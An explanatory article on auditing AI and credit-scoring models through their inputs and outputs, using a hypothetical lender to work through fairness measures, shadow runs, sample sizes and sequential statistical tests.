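# Input-output auditing and random checks of AI systems before high-stakes use

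## What input-output auditing is

In input-output auditing, an auditor gives an AI system cases, records its answers and compares them with the answers it should give. The auditor doesn't need to read the code or look inside the model. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026) defines AI auditing in general as comparing how a system behaves with how it should behave. An audit therefore needs a standard as well as a record of behaviour, and the standard has to exist before testing starts.

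A lender is about to let a model decide 50,000 personal loan applications a year. A model is a procedure that turns data into an estimate, in this case of whether an applicant will repay. US bank supervisors define the term somewhat more narrowly. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a model is a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The input is what the model receives about one applicant: income, existing debts, loan size and borrowing history. The output is what it returns, which here is approve or refuse. The lender's model learned how to get from input to output from the records of old loans. No employee wrote its rules down, so the lender cannot look them up.

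In an input-output audit, "input" means only what the model receives when it decides a case. The old loans that the lender's model learned from are not inputs in this sense, and the auditor may never see them. Researchers sometimes use the word more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, puts training data in the input stage, along with the prompts and parameters that a system receives in use.

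### The four activities

The auditor chooses which inputs to submit. For the lender, this means writing or selecting applications and running them through the model to see the output. One application might come from someone with a good salary and no borrowing history, and another might list monthly income in the box for annual income. The auditor doesn't have to wait for such cases to arise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this kind of testing to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts.

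The auditor also makes random checks, which are close reviews of cases drawn by chance from a defined set. The lender might draw 300 of last year's applications at random, run them through the new model and ask an experienced loan officer to review every answer. Because the sample is random, the auditor can extend the result to all of last year's applications, within a calculable margin of error.

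Neither of these activities can replace the other. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A search for weak spots focuses on cases where trouble seems likely, so its failure rate is not an estimate of how the system performs on average. Suppose the auditor submits 40 deliberately awkward applications and the model gets 10 of them wrong. This proves that the model has a fault, but not that a quarter of the lender's 50,000 decisions will be wrong, because nobody yet knows how common such applications are. Nor would 40 right answers certify the model, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues do work out conditions under which passing a targeted audit counts as certification, but the auditor's search must be good enough to find a failing group wherever one exists. A random check, on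 the other hand, can easily miss a fault that affects one application in a thousand, though at this lender such a fault would affect about fifty people a year.

The auditor can then use many pairs of inputs and outputs to infer the rules that the model seems to follow. For example, approvals might fall sharply once an applicant's debts pass 40% of income, or the length of time at an address might matter more than anyone expected. These rules fit the model's answers, but the model may have reached those answers another way.

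The auditor has to repeat all this at intervals, because an audit describes the system as it was when tested. The lender will retrain its model, and its applicants will change. The Federal Reserve lists changes in products, clients, data and market conditions among the reasons for continued monitoring. Some laws fix the interval. Cen and Alur report that New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires a bias audit before first use and another every year. They call an audit prospective if it takes place before release or tests situations that have not yet arisen, and retrospective if it examines past behaviour. The lender needs a prospective audit now and will need retrospective audits later.

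### How much the auditor can see

Auditors sort their work by how much of the system is open to them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

- Black-box access: the auditor can submit inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities behind the final answer.
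- White-box access: the auditor can see everything inside the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour), and can train it further.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets information about how the developers built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of their own tests.

Input-output auditing requires only black-box access. Cen and Alur point out that the developer therefore doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, and that the same test procedure can be used on many different models and still works after a model's design changes. Black-box access may also be the only kind available. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a lender that buys its model from a vendor may not receive the code, data or methodology, which leaves the lender with much the same access as a regulator or journalist. Cen and Alur consider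 black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, but Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous one.

### Audits, explanations and paperwork

A loan applicant who asks why she was refused wants an explanation of one decision. The lender might tell her that she would have qualified for a slightly smaller loan. That can be true even if the model refuses far too many people like her, and she would have no way of knowing. An audit checks for patterns across many applicants and may not explain her own case. Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a 2019 white paper, similarly distinguishes laypeople, who want grounds to contest a decision, from certification experts, who want to know whether the system is reliable in general.

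Another approach is to review documents, which can be very useful for learning what the developers intended and how they went about it. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, whose news feed around 2017 gave five times as much weight to emoji "reactions" as to likes. The change amplified emotional content, and they suggest that an earlier look at the training procedure might have led the company to question it. But they also stress that the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. Even if the lender's file describes a careful development process, someone still has to test the resulting model.

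In policy writing, "audit" can cover all of this, which causes confusion. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes a bias audit, which is targeted and does not try to be comprehensive, from a regulatory inspection, which examines a system's compliance with rules or norms and needs several tools. An auditor could carry out a bias audit by examining only inputs and outputs, which would be just one of the tools used in an inspection.

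### Where the idea came from

This sense of "audit" comes from the study of discrimination and has little to do with accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development designed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing, and social scientists later sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed examining internet platforms in a similar way.

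Their opening example predates the internet platforms. American Airlines and IBM had built a flight reservation system called SABRE, and the airline's staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen. American arranged the display to favour its own flights, and travel agents began to see long, expensive American connections at the top of the list. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

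Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosing code would be enough for newer systems. A team of engineers writes the code of a large platform, no line of it will contain an instruction to discriminate, and its behavior depends on the data it processes. They cite the discussion site Reddit, which had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what that code did, and people tried to find out partly by feeding data into it and looking at the results. This is the paper's best argument for input-output auditing, since it applies even when the auditor has the code.

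"Auditing Algorithms" (Sandvig et al., 2014) describes five designs: reading the code, surveying users about what they have seen, sending automated queries, running programs that pose as users, and recruiting people as testers. It favours recruited testers, partly because automated queries and false accounts could break US computer-misuse law. An auditor who has a lender's permission doesn't face that problem and can submit thousands of invented loan applications automatically. Earlier housing experiments estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, whereas an algorithm auditor usually has to judge one particular system.

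Google, as a developer, recommended the approach in a 2019 white paper, as one of several substitutes to combine when a system is too complex, or too commercially sensitive, to explain well enough to give people confidence in it. In what the paper calls "investigative audits", the auditor tries a range of inputs and checks that the outputs match the expected results. The other substitutes include easy ways to report errors, appeals against a decision, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. The paper lists code review last, as an extreme possibility where it would not endanger security, privacy or intellectual property. Two years later, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google went further and told officials that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, giving "input/output auditing" as its example. Casper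 and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. Google had a commercial interest in keeping its code closed, but that doesn't show whether the method works.

### High stakes, and the price of finding out late

The more harm a system's mistakes can do, the more testing it should get. In discussing explanations, Google asks how much a decision can change someone's life, how easily the person can contest it and whether there are alternatives. These questions apply fairly well to testing too. A diner who dislikes the table that a restaurant's software chose can ask for another or go elsewhere, but a prisoner at a parole hearing has neither option. The Federal Reserve takes the bank's perspective and uses the term materiality for the combination of a model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects.

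These two views can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A small loan programme may be immaterial to a large bank but still determine whether an applicant can repair the car she needs to get to work. The lender with 50,000 applications a year has a high-stakes system on either view. A refused applicant is better off than the prisoner because she can try another lender, but she may pay more there or be assessed by a similar model.

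If the auditor finds a fault before release, the lender corrects the model and tests it again. This takes staff time and may delay the release, but no applicant is harmed. If the model instead goes live with a fault that wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred, 500 people a year are affected. A lender that discovers the fault after six months has about 250 wrong refusals to find and reopen, and some of those people will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or gone without. A loan officer with the same blind spot would have affected only the applications that officer handled. The Federal Reserve accordingly expects banks to validate a model before its first use in most cases. Its guidance allows exceptions for urgent business needs and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

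An input-output audit can check a lending model for disparate impact before the model is used on real applicants. Disparate impact means that a rule affects a protected group unequally without mentioning the group, whatever the intention. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reported that the lender Earnest would pay $2.5 million, change its practices and report regularly on its compliance. The office's allegations included a failure to test Earnest's lending models for disparate impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

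But a system that passes an audit before release can still develop faults later. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* that Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, sold inaccurate credit scores after "test code" got into a live scoring server. The code, which dated from March 2022, produced wrong scores for hundreds of thousands of consumers, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty, which also covered its mishandling of consumers' disputes. Even a flawless audit of the original scoring model would have missed the fault, because it came from a change to a system already in use. Running a set of test applicants with known correct scores through the server after every software change might well have caught it.

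## Defining a failure and choosing the cases to test

Test applicants with known correct scores could have exposed the Equifax fault because nobody would have disputed what counted as a wrong answer. Most worries about a lending model are vaguer. An auditor can't test a compliance officer's fear that the lender's new model "might be unfair", because no set of outputs would settle it. The auditor has to restate the worry as a claim about inputs and outputs that could prove false, such as "Among last year's applicants, the model's approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points". This claim specifies the cases, the measure and the tolerance, which is the largest gap or failure rate the audit will accept.

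### Kinds of failure

The lender's worries fall into five kinds, and the auditor needs different information to test each one.

| Kind of failure | A testable claim for the lender | What the auditor needs besides the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision against written policy | The model refuses every applicant whose debts exceed 45% of income | The policy and the application |
| Poor prediction | No more than 4% of approved borrowers default within a year | Repayment records |
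| Unequal result between groups | No group's approval rate is below 90% of another's | Each applicant's group |
| Inconsistency on near-identical cases | An extra $1 of income never turns an approval into a refusal | Pairs of applications that differ only in income |
| Instability on repetition | The same application gets the same decision ten times out of ten | Nothing |

A decision can break the lender's policy and still be a correct prediction. For example, the model might approve someone whose debts are 46% of her income, which is over the policy's limit, and she might repay every instalment. The auditor should count policy errors and prediction errors separately, because in cases like this the lender has to decide whether to correct the model or the policy.

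*Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024), which classifies ways to test automated decision-making (ADM) systems, notes that auditors may have fewer tests to choose from if they lack an "oracle", a source of correct answers. The lender has an oracle for the debt limit, since anyone can calculate the ratio from the application. It has to wait a year or more to learn whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Tests for inconsistency and instability don't need an oracle. For example, if the model both approves and refuses the same application, at least one of the answers is wrong.

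A conventional scoring model gives the same score every time, so the repeat test takes minutes and usually turns up no differences, but a language model's answers can vary between runs. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to search hospital notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. With a single run per note, the system's F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect detection, was 0.78. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers ran the detection and grading stages three times and had another model reconcile the answers. Single answers must have varied a good deal for reconciliation to help that much, so a lender that uses a language model to read payslips should take the repeat test seriously.

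### Measuring unequal results

Suppose the lender's model approves a share p₁ = 62% of applicants in group 1 and p₂ = 55% in group 2. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares it approves among the applicants in each group who would repay. There are three common measures for comparing the groups' approval rates.

- Approval gap = |p₁ − p₂| = |0.62 − 0.55| = 0.07, or 7 percentage points
- Adverse impact ratio = p₂ ÷ p₁ = 0.55 ÷ 0.62 = 0.89, with the less favoured group on top
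- Equal opportunity gap = |q₁ − q₂|

The approval rates alone don't determine the equal opportunity gap. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay in group 1 and 700 in group 2. If the model approves 576 of the 800 and 504 of the 700, it approves 72% of those who would repay in each group. The equal opportunity gap is then zero, although the approval gap is still 7 points.

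The gap and the ratio can also give different impressions. Approval rates of 12% and 5% have the same 7-point gap, but the ratio is 0.42, so applicants in the less favoured group are less than half as likely to get a loan. A lender that approves few people should pay more attention to the ratio.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show that the measures can disagree widely on real data. They trained models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and compared the results for men and women, allowing a gap of up to 5 points. One model, trained to give both sexes similar rates of positive predictions, had a gap of only 0.4 points in those rates (the equivalent of the approval gap) but an equal opportunity gap of 32 points. Another model on the same data had gaps of 14 and 2 points respectively, so each model passed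 one test and failed the other.

There is good reason to measure an approval gap without adjusting for income or debt, even though differences in these may explain some of it. Relman Colfax, a law firm, was the independent monitor of Upstart, an online lending platform whose model used data on applicants' education. Its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), used unadjusted gaps because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative. But a lender can also close an approval gap by approving applicants who will not repay, and only the equal opportunity gap would show this. The lender should report both gaps, and treat the equal opportunity gap as an estimate because repayment outcomes for refused applicants are missing.

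### Fixing the tolerance before testing

A ratio of 0.89 passes under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from US hiring guidelines, which requires at least 0.80, but fails under the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used for Upstart. If the lender chooses between these thresholds after seeing its own ratio, it can pick the one that lets it pass.

The lender also can't adopt the hiring rule without further thought. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law, and the National Law Review reported that the federal employment commission planned to rescind parts of them. The lender should write down its own reason for the number it picks and what will happen if the model misses it. In the Upstart case, a ratio below 0.90 required the monitor to look for a model that would do less harm to the disadvantaged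 group, but it was not in itself a legal violation.

Black applicants' approval rate fell below 90% of white applicants', and the monitor identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the difference. The monitor had ruled out any alternative that performed "meaningfully worse", but the parties never agreed on how large a loss of accuracy that meant. The monitor proposed accepting an alternative if its average error fell within the range that chance alone would produce in the existing model's results. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly, and argued that the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse. Upstart had adopted the 0.90 trigger but not the monitor's accuracy standard, and because of the cost it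 planned to use its newer search technique only when the approval ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one.

The parties might not have been able to agree on a number at the start. But by trying, they would have discovered their disagreement before they spent three years on the work, and before a decision about a particular model depended on it.

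The lender also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested two models with equal opportunity gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points. Both exceeded the 5-point tolerance and should have failed, but audits based only on the models' decisions were inconclusive in 80% and 70% of runs. If the lender treats an inconclusive result as a pass, it will release models like these most of the time. Larger samples make inconclusive results less likely, and the next section explains how to choose the sample size.

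### When the correct answer is disputed

A debt limit is easy to check, but a lender may also require "stable employment". Two experienced loan officers can disagree about whether eighteen months of temporary contracts qualifies. If they disagree on 8% of applications, an audit can't show whether the system stays within a 1% tolerance for policy errors, because the measured error rate will depend mainly on who did the review.

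Medical reviewers also disagree. In the immunotherapy study by Gallifant and colleagues, research staff graded the severity of side effects from the same notes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on another. To create reliable reference answers, the researchers had a physician and a research coordinator label small batches independently, then revised the written guidelines until agreement exceeded 0.70 for every type of side effect. The two settled differences by discussion, and an attending oncologist reviewed the cases that needed a ruling. The lender can do the same with two loan officers and a senior colleague. If they still can't agree on a case, the auditor should report it as disputed and leave it out of the error rate.

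Reviewers should not see the model's answer first, because the audit would then partly measure the model against itself. When the research staff saw it first, their agreement rose to 0.85 and 0.82, but the share of their grades that matched the reference answers rose only from 76% to 81%. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the model's suggestions.

### Past records

The audit pool is the set of cases from which the auditor draws test inputs. The obvious choice is the lender's own past applications, which are realistic and already on hand, and some of which have known repayment outcomes. The auditor should use held-out records, meaning those the developers kept out of training, because a model can do well on cases it was trained on and still do badly on new ones. If the model comes from a vendor, the lender may be unable to confirm which records the vendor used. The safest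 choice is applications that arrived after training ended. If the auditor instead splits older records at random, they should keep all of a borrower's loans on the same side of the split.

Recent records also give a better estimate of how the model will perform as the population changes. Relman Colfax trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on Upstart loans from before December 2018. On a random hold-out from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on Upstart's confidential scale. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse. An auditor who tested only on the random hold-out might have rejected a model that did nearly as well as the baseline on later loans. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to drop from the alternative, so some information from the test periods had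 leaked into its design. Upstart had also approved all the loans, so the test couldn't measure how refused applicants would have performed.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, which hospitals call a silent trial, the new system processes live cases but nobody uses its outputs to make decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that revealed a complete failure. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The team trained it on 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients, and it scored an AUROC of 0.90 on a random 20% of the original data. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

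From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients. Clinicians treated the infants as usual without seeing the predictions, which a separate team recorded, and the researchers later collected the decisions about surgery. On 523 observations from 150 patients, AUROC fell to 0.50. The model had classified every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

The new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, so the team first gave the model age and side as extra inputs. AUROC barely moved, to 0.51. Then they noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised AUROC to 0.85, but this was weak evidence on its own because the team had found the fix by experimenting on the same cases. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 new observations,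 where it scored 0.91 but still wrongly flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

No test on the original records could have caught the file-format fault, because the random test set came from the same data as the training images. A lender could have a similar problem if its archive stores annual income and its live application form sends monthly income. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that silent evaluation can reveal missing inputs and delays but does not show that the system benefits anyone, because nobody acts on the system's output.

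Smaller declines may be common. The immunotherapy system scored 0.92 on 263 past notes but between 0.72 and 0.79 on 884 live ones. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to new record templates and a wider mix of cases. Silent trials also have no standard design. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in how researchers ran them.

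The main drawback for the lender is time. Eight weeks of applications are enough to compare approval rates, but not to find out who repays. Even later, the lender will see repayment only from people its existing process approved. A short run may also miss seasonal applicants and rare cases.

### Constructed, purchased and volunteered cases

The auditor can construct rare cases. An invented application can put debts at 44.9% or 45.1% of income, leave a field blank or describe a situation that the lender sees once in five years. The auditor knows the right answer under the policy because they designed the case. But invented applicants never repay or default, so they can't test how well the system predicts repayment. The system's failure rate on invented cases also can't be extended to real applicants, and some combinations of details may never occur in real life.

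Software can also generate synthetic datasets that imitate real records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) warn that this may remove outliers, who are more likely to belong to minorities. They also simulated audits of two models, one for reoffending and one for health coverage, and found that stripping down or anonymising individual records could make estimates of gaps between groups unreliable. An outside auditor who buys data, or accepts a privacy-protected extract from the lender, may have the same problem. Purchased records may also describe people who would never apply to this lender.

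People can volunteer their own records when a company won't cooperate. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, more than 3,000 people donated their credit reports to a campaign about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. Journalists analysed about 2,000 of the reports and found people with rather poor ratings although SCHUFA held no negative information about them. The journalists stressed that the data were not representative, so the reports showed that such ratings existed but not how common they were. People with puzzling scores have more reason to take part. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) notes that people who complete a donation may also differ from those who are willing but don't finish, and that trust in the researchers affects who succeeds.

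### A plan for the lender

The lender has its own applications, so it doesn't need to buy data or ask for volunteers. A shadow run suits its policy and group tests because it uses current applicants and the real data feed. The prediction test has to use past loans, and constructed cases can cover situations that won't come up in eight ordinary weeks. The plan might read as follows.

The lender will run the new model in shadow for eight weeks, on about 7,700 applications, while its existing process makes every decision. Two loan officers who can't see the model's answers will check a random sample against the written policy, and a senior officer will rule on their disagreements. The model fails if it gets more than 1% of these cases wrong, leaving out any that remain disputed. The auditor will calculate approval gaps and adverse impact ratios on all the shadow-run applications, using estimates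 where group data are missing. If any ratio is below 0.90, the lender will search for a model with a smaller gap and adopt it as long as expected loan losses rise by no more than 2%. The auditor will also compare forecast and actual default rates on loans made after the training data end, and the model fails if they differ by more than one percentage point. Finally, the auditor will construct 500 applications, including near-identical pairs, cases on either side of each policy limit and forms with missing entries, and submit each one ten times. The model fails if any application gets different decisions across its ten submissions. If a result is inconclusive, the lender will not release the model until further cases settle it. The lender's head of risk will sign the plan before anyone sees a result.

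## Random checks and what a clean sample shows

If the two loan officers check 300 randomly chosen applications from the shadow run and agree with the model on every one, the model could still be making mistakes. A model that gets one application in 200 wrong would produce a clean sample of this size, meaning one with no failures, about 22% of the time. But the auditor can calculate how high the error rate would have to be for a clean sample to be surprising.

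### The rule of three

Let p be the share of all applications that the model gets wrong. One randomly drawn application turns out right with probability 1 − p, so n of them all turn out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises. Statisticians usually count 5% as surprising, so the auditor solves for the p that reaches it:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

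If an audit of 300 files finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. At 50,000 applications a year, a 1% error rate would mean about 500 wrong decisions. The limit has 95% confidence because, if the true error rate were 1% or more, at most one audit in twenty would find no errors. The chance that this model's error rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, since it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

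The rule works only if the files are picked at random. If a branch manager picks them, 300 clean files support no limit. The rule also requires that reviewers notice every mistake. If the loan officers catch only 80% of wrong decisions, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, which is 625 decisions a year. No reviewer can tell from a file whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To learn that, the lender has to approve some such applicants at random.

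If a fault affects one application in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including no affected applications. The officers would have to check about 3,000 applications to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

### How many files the lender should check

Under the lender's plan, the model fails if it gets more than 1% of the checked cases wrong. A model can pass this check even if it gets more than 1% of all applications wrong, because the error rate in a sample can be lower than the overall rate. With 300 files, a model passes if it makes three errors or fewer, so one that gets 2% of all applications wrong would pass about 15% of the time.

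To show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%, the lender should set the sample size together with the maximum number of errors it will accept. Under each row below, a model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing.

| Files checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
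| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% | 46% |

The smallest test, of 299 files, protects applicants as well as the largest does, but it often fails good models. A model that gets only one application in 500 wrong would fail it 45% of the time, and the lender might then spend months repairing a model that already worked. Checking 773 files, a tenth of the shadow run, seems worth the officers' time.

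### The margin of error on a gap

The same reasoning applies to differences between groups. Suppose the auditor draws 400 applicants from each group, and the model approves 62% of the first and 55% of the second. The 95% confidence interval is the observed gap plus or minus

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With these numbers, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2356/400 + 0.2475/400) = 0.068. The approval gap is therefore 7 ± 6.8 points, or between 0.2 and 13.8 points. The auditor can say there is probably a gap, but not whether it exceeds a 5-point tolerance. A similar calculation puts the adverse impact ratio between 0.79 and just under 1.00. This range includes both the 0.80 and 0.90 thresholds, so the lender could pass or fail on either.

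The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs four times as many cases to halve it. To shrink it to 2 points, the distance between this gap and the tolerance, the auditor would need about 4,600 applicants from each group, but the shadow run has only about 7,700 in total. Even if they were split evenly between the groups, the interval would run from 4.8 to 9.2 points.

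The 7,700 are every applicant from those eight weeks, so the gap has no margin of error as a description of that period. But the lender wants to know how the model will treat next year's applicants, and for that purpose the eight weeks are a nonrandom sample.

### Stratified sampling

Simple random samples contain few members of small groups. If 10% of the lender's applicants are self-employed, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the audit pool into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each.

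Suppose the officers check 150 applications from employees and 150 from self-employed people, and find 3 errors in the first set and 15 in the second. The error rates are 2% and 10%. It would be wrong to report 18 errors in 300, or 6%, because the sample contains far too many self-employed people. The auditor has to weight each rate by the group's real share of applications:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

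The margin on this overall rate is 2.1 points, slightly worse than the 1.9 points of a simple random sample of 300, but the margin on the self-employed rate falls from about 11 points to 5. An auditor who cares only about the overall rate should instead make each stratum's sample proportional to its share of applications times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's error rate and the square root measures how much its results vary. Here that means about 242 employees and 58 self-employed people, with an overall margin of 1.8 points. The auditor won't know the error rates in advance and would have to guess them from a small pilot.

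### Testing many subgroups

An auditor who tests 20 subgroups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each subgroup to 0.25%. This raises the multiplier in the margin of error from 1.96 to 3.02, so the auditor needs about 2.4 times as many cases for the same precision. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms and detects more real gaps.

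Whether to correct for testing many subgroups depends on who has the burden of proof. If the auditor must prove that a subgroup is over the tolerance before the model fails, the correction makes sound models less likely to fail by chance. If the lender must prove that every subgroup is within the tolerance before release, no correction is needed, because a model with one bad subgroup would have to pass the test for that subgroup, and its chance of doing so is at most 5% however many others the auditor tests. The second arrangement is safer for a high-stakes system, but when subgroups are small, many sound models will fail because the lender has too little data to prove that they are within the tolerance.

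### Stopping early

An auditor can't simply run an ordinary test after every batch of files and stop when it shows a problem, even if five errors in the first 80 files make checking the other 693 seem wasteful. Each test is another chance of a false alarm. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried this method on real datasets, including one of credit defaults, and the false alarm rate exceeded 50% in some settings.

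Abraham Wald's sequential test, which dates from the 1940s, solves the problem by setting the stopping points in advance. For the lender's policy errors it works as follows:

1. The auditor picks one error rate below the tolerance and one above it, say 0.5% and 2%.
2. After each file, the auditor compares how likely the result is under the two rates. A wrong decision is four times as likely from the 2% model, so the auditor adds ln 4, or 1.386, to a running total. A right decision is slightly less likely from the 2% model, so the auditor subtracts 0.0152.
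3. The model fails if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and passes if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted risk of failing the 0.5% model, and β is the accepted risk of passing the 2% model. If both are 5%, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94.

The model passes if the first 194 files are clean and fails if three errors turn up in the first 80. On average, the auditor would check about 325 files for a model with a 0.5% error rate and 205 for one with a 2% rate, while a fixed-size test with the same risks would take about 590. A model with an error rate near the 1% tolerance would take about 400 files and have a roughly even chance of passing.

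Wald's test compares two exact values, but a claim such as "the gap is at most 5 points" covers a range. Pitsiorlas and colleagues handle this with a generalised likelihood ratio. After each case, their procedure finds the pair of approval rates with a gap of at most 5 points that best fits the results so far, and the best-fitting pair with a larger gap. The logarithm of the ratio between the two fits replaces Wald's running total. The model fails if this value reaches 2.77 and passes if it falls to −1.56. If it reaches neither within 4,000 cases, the audit is inconclusive.

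In the example with 400 applicants per group and a 7-point gap, the total would be only about 0.17. At the same approval rates, the auditor would need around 6,700 applicants per group to reach 2.77.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues use boundaries that correspond to α = 5% and β = 20%, so a model needs less evidence to pass than to fail. A lender should probably want the reverse. The researchers also describe the boundaries as working thresholds and don't guarantee those error rates. In 20 runs on each of several models, their procedure never passed a model whose decisions should have made it fail, but it failed one sound model twice.

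They ran the audits with three levels of access: decisions only, the model's probability scores, and its logits, the raw values that it converts into probabilities. These are the average numbers of cases for four of their tests, all with a 5-point tolerance:

| Measure | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Approval gap | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
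| Equal opportunity gap | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | Mostly inconclusive |
| Equal opportunity gap | 7.5 points | Mostly inconclusive | Mostly inconclusive | Mostly inconclusive |

Auditors can detect a large gap quickly with any kind of access. When the gap is closer to the tolerance, audits take longer or don't finish. Even with a 9.2-point gap, a quarter of the decision-only audits were inconclusive. Access to scores and logits reduced the work in some tests but not in others, partly because it changes what the auditor is measuring. Two groups can have equal approval rates but different average scores, so a score audit may not measure what the plan intended.

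In the last row, where most sequential audits were inconclusive, a fixed sample of 3,362 cases gave the right verdict every time. The comparison is unfair to the sequential test because those cases were the entire relevant pool, and a complete count can't be wrong about the pool. But it does suggest that the auditor should use the whole pool when running another case takes almost no time or money, as when the lender tests its own model. Stopping early is worthwhile when each case takes up a loan officer's time or incurs a vendor's fee.

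### Evidence the auditor can inspect at any time

When a lender monitors its model after release, the monitoring has no natural end date, and the lender will want to look at the results every week. Chugg and colleagues offer a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks and for whatever reason the auditor stops. They present it as a series of bets by a sceptic who thinks the model treats two groups differently.

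The sceptic starts with $1. Each round, the auditor draws one applicant from each group, and before seeing the decisions the sceptic bets a fraction λ of the money that the model will favour group 1. If the model approves the group 1 applicant and refuses the other, the sceptic's money is multiplied by 1 + λ. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 1 − λ, and if both applicants get the same answer it doesn't change. If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses balance on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore declare a gap whenever the money reaches $20, with a false alarm risk of at most 5% over the whole audit.

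With approval rates of 62% and 55% and a bet of about 14% each round, the sceptic would need roughly 600 pairs. In practice the sceptic doesn't know the best bet, so Chugg and colleagues adjust λ after each round based on earlier results.

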